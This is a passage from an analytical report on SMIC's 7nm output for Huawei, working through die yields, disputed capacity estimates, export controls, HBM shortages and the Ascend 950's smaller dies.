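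| Assumption about defects | Implied yield, Kirin 9000S (107 mm²) | Implied yield, Kirin 9020 (137 mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 77% | 72% |
| Clustered, *c* = 2 | 70% | 64% |
| Strongly clustered, *c* = 1 | 61% | 55% |

So Allen's two yields are compatible if defects cluster. The TSMC figures cannot show whether they do, because setting *c* to 2 lowers the A12's predicted yield only from about 91 to about 90 percent.

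Redundant circuits on the die would have a similar effect. Allen counts a 910B as fully functional if it has no defects or "no defects that negatively impact performance", so a flaw in a redundant circuit doesn't disqualify it. The 20 percent would then include some flawed dies, and the true defect density would be higher than 0.24. If defects in a fifth of the 910B die were harmless, for example, the simple formula would give the Kirin 9000S a yield of 72 percent instead of 77.

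There is some evidence that Huawei does work around faulty parts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found at least four models of the 910B, with between 20 and 25 active AI cores, compared with 30 to 32 in the first Ascend 910. CSET suggested that low yields had forced Huawei to disable cores, or that Huawei had shrunk the die to get more chips from each wafer. A smaller die is very unlikely, because the later measurement showed that the 910B is nearly 50% larger than the 456-square-millimetre die it replaced. Huawei may still have designed the chip with fewer cores to make room for the extra on-chip memory.

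Finally, "usable" may mean different things for the two products. Allen doesn't define it for phone chips. If his sources counted slow or power-hungry phone chips as failures, their range would be lower than one calculated from defects alone.

### Twenty percent or forty?

Two weeks before Allen's paper came out, the Financial Times reported a much better yield. Two people with knowledge of the matter told the newspaper that Huawei had raised the yield on its latest AI chips from 20 percent to nearly 40 percent in a year, according to TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025). The newspaper also reported that the improvement had made the Ascend line profitable for the first time and that Huawei was aiming for 60 percent.

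Allen's industry sources told him this was wrong and that the yield was still 20 percent. TrendForce's *Huawei Set to Mass-Produce Ascend 910C AI Chips by Early 2025* (2024) had relayed the same figure from Reuters the previous November. Huawei did not immediately respond to Fortune's request for comment (Lim 2025, *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have 'narrowed' AI gap with U.S*). The accounts therefore roughly agree on SMIC's starting yield but differ on whether it improved during 2024.

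Allen suggested that the Financial Times's sources had included chips that work with degraded performance. This is consistent with the newspaper's definition of yield, which Wccftech quotes as "the percentage of functional chips". If so, the two reports could both be right, with 20 percent of dies fully working and another 20 percent partly working. Allen added that Huawei's customers have little interest in the degraded chips. That seems at odds with CSET's finding that Huawei offers several grades of 910B, though some of those grades may not sell well.

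The phone yields support the lower figure of 20 percent, but only weakly, because the phone range comes from the same kind of source. A 40 percent yield on the 910B would imply about 83 percent on the Kirin 9020, or 80 percent with *c* set at 2, and Allen's sources reported nothing that high. But Patel and colleagues had heard in 2023 that SMIC's defect density was about 0.14, which implies a 39 percent yield on the 910B, so 40 percent is plausible for a process of that quality. The anonymous sources disagree about whether SMIC had such a process in early 2025.

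### What 20,000 wafers could make

The 910B's size also provides a check on Allen's 2023 claim that SMIC could make perhaps 10 million AI chips a year "even at low yields". CSIS estimates that about 80 of these dies fit on a wafer. The wafer has the area of 106 dies, but large rectangles leave a lot of unused space at the edge of a circle.

35,000 wafers × 12 months × 80 dies = 33.6 million dies a year

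Ten million working chips would require a yield of about 30 percent. That yield is low by industry standards, so the 2023 claim was coherent, but 30 percent is 1.5 times the 20 percent yield Allen reported in 2025. At 20 percent, the same wafers would produce 6.7 million working chips.

SMIC's actual production in early 2025 would have given fewer still:

20,000 wafers × 12 months × 80 dies × 20 percent = 3.84 million good dies a year

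Huawei's more powerful chip, the Ascend 910C, uses two 910B dies in one package. Industry sources said that about 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging. The 3.84 million dies would therefore make 1.92 million 910Cs before packaging losses and 1.44 million after. At the target of 50,000 WPM, with no improvement in yield, the number left after packaging losses would be 3.6 million a year.

These totals apply only if SMIC makes nothing but Ascend dies on its 7nm lines, which Allen considered unlikely. Huawei also needs 7nm chips for laptops, data centres, telecoms equipment and, above all, phones. At a 70 percent yield, chips for the 60 million phones forecast for 2024 would have taken about 13,000 wafers a month, or 18,200 at 50 percent. SMIC could have made enough chips for the forecast, but only by using two thirds or more of its 7nm production. Epoch AI says that Huawei's phones ship "in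 the tens of millions", which is too broad to show whether sales reached 60 million.

The remaining 1,800 to 7,000 wafers a month would yield roughly 350,000 to 1.3 million good Ascend dies a year. Huawei's reported plan for 2025 fell within that range. According to Tsai and Li in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, the company wanted 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs. Not counting packaging losses, that would take 500,000 good dies, or about 2,600 wafers a month at a 20 percent yield.

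### Huawei's dies from TSMC, and the new controls

Huawei had a large stock of those dies from TSMC, so it did not have to rely on SMIC for them. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies for shell companies acting for Huawei, in violation of US export controls, and that Huawei had all of them. They were enough for a million 910Cs, or about 750,000 after packaging losses. At 16 good dies per wafer, SMIC would have needed more than six months of its entire 7nm production to make that many dies.

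The number is believable. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7nm wafers from TSMC in 2024 through a company called Sophgo. At $10,000 a wafer, the price Allen assumed in 2023, that would buy 50,000 wafers holding 4 million dies. About half, or 2 million, would work at the defect density implied by the A100. Epoch AI also cites a teardown of a 910C that found TSMC dies, so Ascend sales in this period don't measure SMIC's output.

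Washington had tightened its October 2022 export controls in October 2023 and again in December 2024, and its allies had adopted similar ones (CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*). The October 2023 update stopped Nvidia from selling China the A800 and H800, slightly weakened versions of its best chips. This gave Chinese companies more reason to buy from Huawei, and so indirectly from SMIC. Even so, Nvidia reportedly shipped a million H20s, a still weaker model, to China in 2024, much as Allen had expected.

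In December 2024 the United States restricted HBM sales to all of China. HBM is the memory that goes beside the processor in most leading AI chips. The plan had leaked in August, and Allen compared the delay to "attacking without the surprise". By his account, Huawei had stockpiled at least a year's supply.

The Commerce Department announced the Foundry Rule on 15 January 2025, aiming it at the shell companies. The rule allows foundries such as TSMC to make advanced chips only for approved customers. If it works, Huawei will depend on Chinese foundries for new AI dies once its stock from TSMC runs out, and SN2 was the only active 7nm line in China. Allen still saw a possible gap, because an approved chip designer could be tempted to buy from TSMC on Huawei's behalf.

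## What SMIC has produced since 2025

Allen's sources expected SMIC to go from about 20,000 wafers a month at 7nm to 50,000 by the end of 2025. Later figures differ on how close it came. Some put SMIC near the target, while one puts all of China below 20,000 early in 2026. Part of the difference is real, and part arises because the figures count different things.

### Capacity, wafers, dies and finished chips

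Reports on SMIC mix up four measures: installed capacity, wafer output, good dies and finished AI chips. Wafer output falls below capacity when some machines are idle or engineers are still tuning them. A finished AI chip needs memory and packaging as well as good dies, and those dies may come from a foundry other than SMIC.

The highest figures are for capacity. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis projected capacity at 7nm and below of 60,000 WPM for 2026 and 80,000 for 2027, up from its projection of 45,000 for the end of 2025. The investment bank Jefferies put 2025 capacity at nearly 50,000.

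The lowest figure is for output. KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, republished from Nikkei Asia, cites two people who said China was making fewer than 20,000 wafers of relatively advanced chips and wanted to reach 100,000 in one to two years. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* repeated the numbers in February 2026. Neither gives a period, but the figure must be monthly, because 20,000 wafers a year at a yield of 20 to 30 percent would supply fewer than 500,000 good 910B dies and leave nothing for phones. The national figure is in effect SMIC's, since Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive*, a Reuters report, says SMIC was still the only Chinese company able to make 7nm chips in March 2026.

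Morgan Stanley estimated only SMIC's output for AI chips, mainly Huawei's. It expected 7,000 wafers a month in 2025 and a yield of 30 percent by the end of the year. These numbers come from Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, which took them from a snippet of the bank's report on social media. With 80 dies on a wafer, they imply about 2 million good 910B dies a year, or 1.3 million if the yield stayed at 20 percent. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, or about 2.5 million dies.

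Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output of finished Ascend chips differ by a factor of four. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the US Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year. SemiAnalysis called that number "significantly off the mark" and estimated 805,000. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000 for 2025 and forecast 1.5 million for 2026.

| Measure | Estimate | Source and date |
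|---|---|---|
| SMIC's capacity, 7nm and below | 45,000 WPM at end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 | SemiAnalysis, September 2025 |
| SMIC's 7nm capacity | nearly 50,000 WPM in 2025 | Jefferies |
| Advanced wafers made in China | under 20,000 a month | Nikkei Asia on KrASIA, February 2026 |
| SMIC wafers for AI chips, mainly Ascend | 7,000 WPM in 2025 | Morgan Stanley, in Wccftech |
| Good Ascend dies from SMIC | about 2.5 million in 2025 | SemiAnalysis, September 2025 |
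| Finished Ascend chips | at most 200,000 in 2025 | Kessler, June 2025 |
| Finished Ascend chips | 805,000 in 2025 | SemiAnalysis, September 2025 |
| Finished Ascend chips | 800,000 in 2025, 1.5 million in 2026 | Epoch AI, 2026 |

The difference between capacity and output can't by itself explain the gap between 45,000 and less than 20,000, because more than half of SMIC's advanced capacity would have had to sit idle while chip designers were competing for it. Timing may explain some of the gap, since SemiAnalysis was forecasting a year-end figure and a new line takes months to reach full production. The anonymous sources may also have been using old numbers.

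Huawei's needs provide a rough check on estimates of SMIC's output. Chips for 60 million phones would take 13,000 to 18,000 wafers a month at the yields Allen reported, and adding Morgan Stanley's figure for AI wafers brings the total to between 20,000 and 25,000. Huawei could therefore have made everything it was thought to be making in 2025 with about half the capacity SemiAnalysis projected. This calculation leaves out SMIC's other 7nm customers, such as the AI chip designer Cambricon, and nobody has confirmed the 60 million phones. Even so, it makes a 2025 output of between 20,000 and 30,000 wafers a month more plausible than one near 45,000.

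### What the Ascend count leaves out

Ascend shipments are an even worse measure of SMIC's output than CSIS's figures suggested, because Huawei got so many dies from TSMC. SemiAnalysis estimates that it got more than 2.9 million, well above CSIS's 2 million. It also estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were two-die 910Cs. Those shipments would have used 2 to 2.2 million dies, not counting those lost in packaging, so TSMC's dies could have covered nearly all of Huawei's Ascend production in both years.

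The same stock may help explain Kessler's low number. A count of only the Ascends with SMIC dies would be far below Huawei's total. At a 20 percent yield, with a quarter of the chips failing in packaging, making 200,000 910Cs would take only about 2,800 SMIC wafers a month.

SMIC probably also made dies that Huawei could not use straight away. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei had the dies for far more than 805,000 chips in 2025 but lacked the memory to go with them. (Its numbers are not entirely consistent. SMIC's dies alone were supposed to be enough for nearly 1.5 million chips, yet it puts Huawei's production with unlimited memory at 1.175 million.)

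### N+3 and the Kirin 9030

SMIC's newest process in volume production is N+3, which Huawei uses for the Kirin 9030 phone processor. For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took the chip apart at SemiAnalysis's laboratory and compared it with a cheap MediaTek phone chip made on TSMC's N6, a later version of TSMC's 7nm process that uses some EUV. They calculated transistor density from the areas of two common logic circuits, weighted to resemble a real design. By this measure, N+3 has 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre and N6 has 107.7 million.

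SMIC achieved this by shrinking its standard logic blocks. The blocks' height and gate spacing are each about 9.5 percent smaller than on N+2, so a block takes up 18 percent less area. SMIC also saved space by placing each gate's electrical contact directly above the working part of the transistor, which TSMC did not do on N6.

The lines in SMIC's lowest layer of wiring repeat every 32.5nm. That is too fine for double patterning, so without EUV, SMIC appears to use self-aligned quadruple patterning. The equivalent layer on N6 has a spacing of about 40nm and needs only double patterning. SMIC's spacing is also tighter than the 36nm in Intel's latest processors, but Ahmad and Wagner warn against reading much into that, because this layer only carries short connections inside each block of logic. The comparison with N6 shows that SMIC accepted heavier multipatterning to match the density of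 an older TSMC process, but not what yield SMIC gets.

N+3 has about half the density of TSMC's N3P, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 224 million transistors per square millimetre. The efficiency gap is wider. One of Apple's low-power cores does 20 percent more integer work than the Kirin's fastest core and draws 1 watt instead of 4.5, so it does more than five times as much work per watt. Apple's superior design accounts for part of this gap. Ahmad and Wagner note that even Apple's 2020 M1 was 57 percent faster than the Kirin at similar power. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, also describes a chip that has become denser but remains well behind its global peers in efficiency.

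Whether this counts as progress beyond 7nm depends partly on how the process is labelled. Allen testified in December 2025 that SMIC had been stuck at 7nm. Some of the sources in the KrASIA report call SMIC's newer technology "five-nanometer-like", and N+3 is meant to perform like a 5nm process. N+3's measured density is closer to Allen's description. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a future N+4 could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, on a par with TSMC's 5nm process. N+3 is about 18 percent less dense than that. SMIC has still made progress within the 7nm class. The Kirin 9030 is about the same size as its predecessor but has an extra processor core, larger caches and 50 percent more graphics units.

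To reach the density of N+4, its next process, SMIC would have to shorten the logic blocks again and probably use quadruple patterning on at least one more layer of wiring. Ahmad and Wagner think each change is plausible but expect the two together to take longer and cost more than the move from N+2 to N+3. Epoch AI expects N+4 to appear in Huawei's AI chips in late 2028 and doubts that SMIC can print anything denser than a 5nm equivalent this decade.

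### Smaller dies for the Ascend 950

The Ascend 950, Huawei's flagship AI chip for 2026, also uses N+3. Like the 910C, it has two logic dies, but Huawei shrank each from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably did this to improve yield, because it could no longer count on TSMC's dies and had to design for SMIC's defect rate.

The arithmetic supports this. By the simple yield formula, a process that yields 20 percent on a 665-square-millimetre die yields about 38 percent on a 400-square-millimetre die. A wafer also fits roughly 140 of the smaller dies instead of 80, because each takes up less area and less of the wafer's edge is wasted.

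| | 910B die | Ascend 950 die |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 665 mm² | about 400 mm² |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | about 140 |
| Yield at the same defect density | 20% | 38% |
| Good dies per wafer | 16 | 53 |
| Working silicon per wafer | 10,600 mm² | 21,200 mm² |

Each wafer therefore produces about twice as much working silicon. If defects cluster strongly, the yield on the smaller die would be about 29 percent, and the gain would be closer to 50 percent. Huawei loses less logic per die than the reduction in area suggests, because N+3 is denser. A 400-square-millimetre N+3 die holds about as much logic as 490 square millimetres of N+2.

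The table assumes that N+3 has as few defects as N+2, but a newer process with more patterning steps may well have more. Even so, a yield of only 19 percent on the smaller die would match the old output of working silicon. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also treats smaller dies with advanced packaging, along with a doubling of SMIC's wafer capacity, as a way for China to offset the export controls.

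### Memory or wafers?

SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI both think HBM limits Huawei's production more than SMIC does. According to SemiAnalysis, China had bought 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of the December 2024 controls and their compliance deadline. SemiAnalysis expected this stock to run out around the end of 2025. It thought China's main memory maker, CXMT, could supply enough HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026, and that Huawei's production would therefore fall.

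Epoch AI instead expects production to nearly double, to 1.5 million chips in 2026. It has much the same view of Chinese HBM, which it thinks will support about 240,000 of them. In its forecast, another 750,000 are a version of the Ascend 950 that probably uses slower memory, similar to that in phones, instead of HBM. A further 430,000 are 910Cs that use up the foreign stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025, and the last 80,000 depend on newly smuggled HBM. Huawei has thus worked around the shortage partly by accepting a worse chip, which moves 1.6 terabytes of data a second to and from memory, compared with 4 for the version with HBM.

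SemiAnalysis also reports that in trade talks, Beijing asked Washington to relax the HBM controls but did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC. This suggests that China felt the shortage of HBM most, though Beijing may also have asked for what it thought it could get.

The opposing view is that China is short of wafers. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's limited capacity a constraint "more immediate than design capability". They compare it only with design, so China could be short of memory too. KrASIA reports that central and local governments help decide how much capacity each chip designer gets, with Huawei first, followed by Cambricon and Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head. Officials would have little reason to ration capacity if SMIC had plenty to spare.

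Whether the shortage of wafers or of memory matters more depends on the disputed wafer figures. If SMIC made all the dies for Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips, at the yields in the table above, it would need about 7,800 wafers a month, or 10,500 if a quarter of the chips failed in packaging. The higher figure is about a sixth of the 60,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis projects for 2026. If that projection is right, memory is clearly the tighter limit. If SMIC is still making fewer than 20,000 wafers a month, the same chips would take about half of them, and Huawei's phones could use up the rest. Smaller designers could then be left without wafers even while Huawei's main problem was memory.

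### Hua Hong and the other new factories

SMIC is about to stop being China's only 7nm producer. Huali Microelectronics, part of the Hua Hong group, is preparing a 7nm line at its Fab 6 in Shanghai and plans to have capacity for a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to Dawn. Huawei has been working with Huali on the technology, and Biren, an AI chip designer that lost access to TSMC in 2023, is using the line for a prototype. Hua Hong's listed chipmaking company has since issued shares to buy 97.5 percent of Huali (Chen, 2026, *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake*).

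Some of the know-how comes from SMIC itself, which is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong because the government told it to, according to Ahmad and Wagner. KrASIA reports that SMIC is also trying to repeat its Shanghai methods at its plants in Beijing, and that several companies linked to Huawei are preparing advanced lines in southern China. The goal of 100,000 wafers covers all of these companies, so China could reach it even if SMIC alone fell well short. Because of the work in Beijing, output at SN2 is also becoming a less complete measure of SMIC's own production.

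All of these factories still depend on foreign equipment, especially for lithography. SMIC makes its 7nm chips with ASML's immersion machines, which are DUV tools that print through a film of water to get finer lines. SemiAnalysis reported in September 2025 that one older ASML model capable of 7nm work could still be exported to China, including to some SMIC plants. It added that Japan and the Netherlands often match American controls six months later or not at all, which gives Chinese buyers time to stock up.

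Chinese toolmakers have made less progress in lithography. In November 2026 Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment displayed a model of a new lithography machine and said that several units had together processed more than 10 million wafers on Chinese production lines, according to Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. It is a dry machine, without the water film, so it could replace ASML's machines on some of the coarser layers of a 7nm chip but not on the finest ones.

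### SMIC's results for the third quarter of 2026

SMIC's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $3.19 billion, up 33.9 percent on a year earlier, and the company used 97.3 percent of its capacity, according to *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. SMIC breaks its revenue down by end product, region and wafer size, but not by process node.

SMIC's total capacity doesn't help decide between the SemiAnalysis and Nikkei figures either, because both would fit easily within it. SMIC reports a capacity of 1.117 million 200mm-equivalent wafers a month, or about 496,000 of the 300mm wafers it uses for 7nm. SemiAnalysis's 60,000 wafers a month would be 12 percent of that, and Nikkei's 20,000 would be 4 percent.

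If SMIC charges about the $10,000 a wafer that Allen assumed in 2023, its revenue puts a loose upper limit on how many advanced wafers it makes. At that price, 60,000 wafers a month would bring in $1.8 billion a quarter, nearly three fifths of SMIC's wafer revenue. Its other wafers would then have to sell for less than half the company's average price, which seems too low. But SMIC's real price is unknown, and at $5,000 a wafer this problem mostly disappears. Phone chips of every kind brought in only about $440 million in the quarter. Even if all of that came from Kirin processors at $10,000 a wafer, it would account for fewer than 15,000 wafers a month.

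SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, attributed the growth to demand for AI-related power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers, according to Ma. He did not mention 7nm, but SMIC has reason to keep quiet about anything more advanced than these products, and an executive told Nikkei Asia that the company avoids describing any of its plants as "advanced". Zhao also said the industry expects a severe shortage of foundry capacity in 2027, lasting until at least mid-2028.
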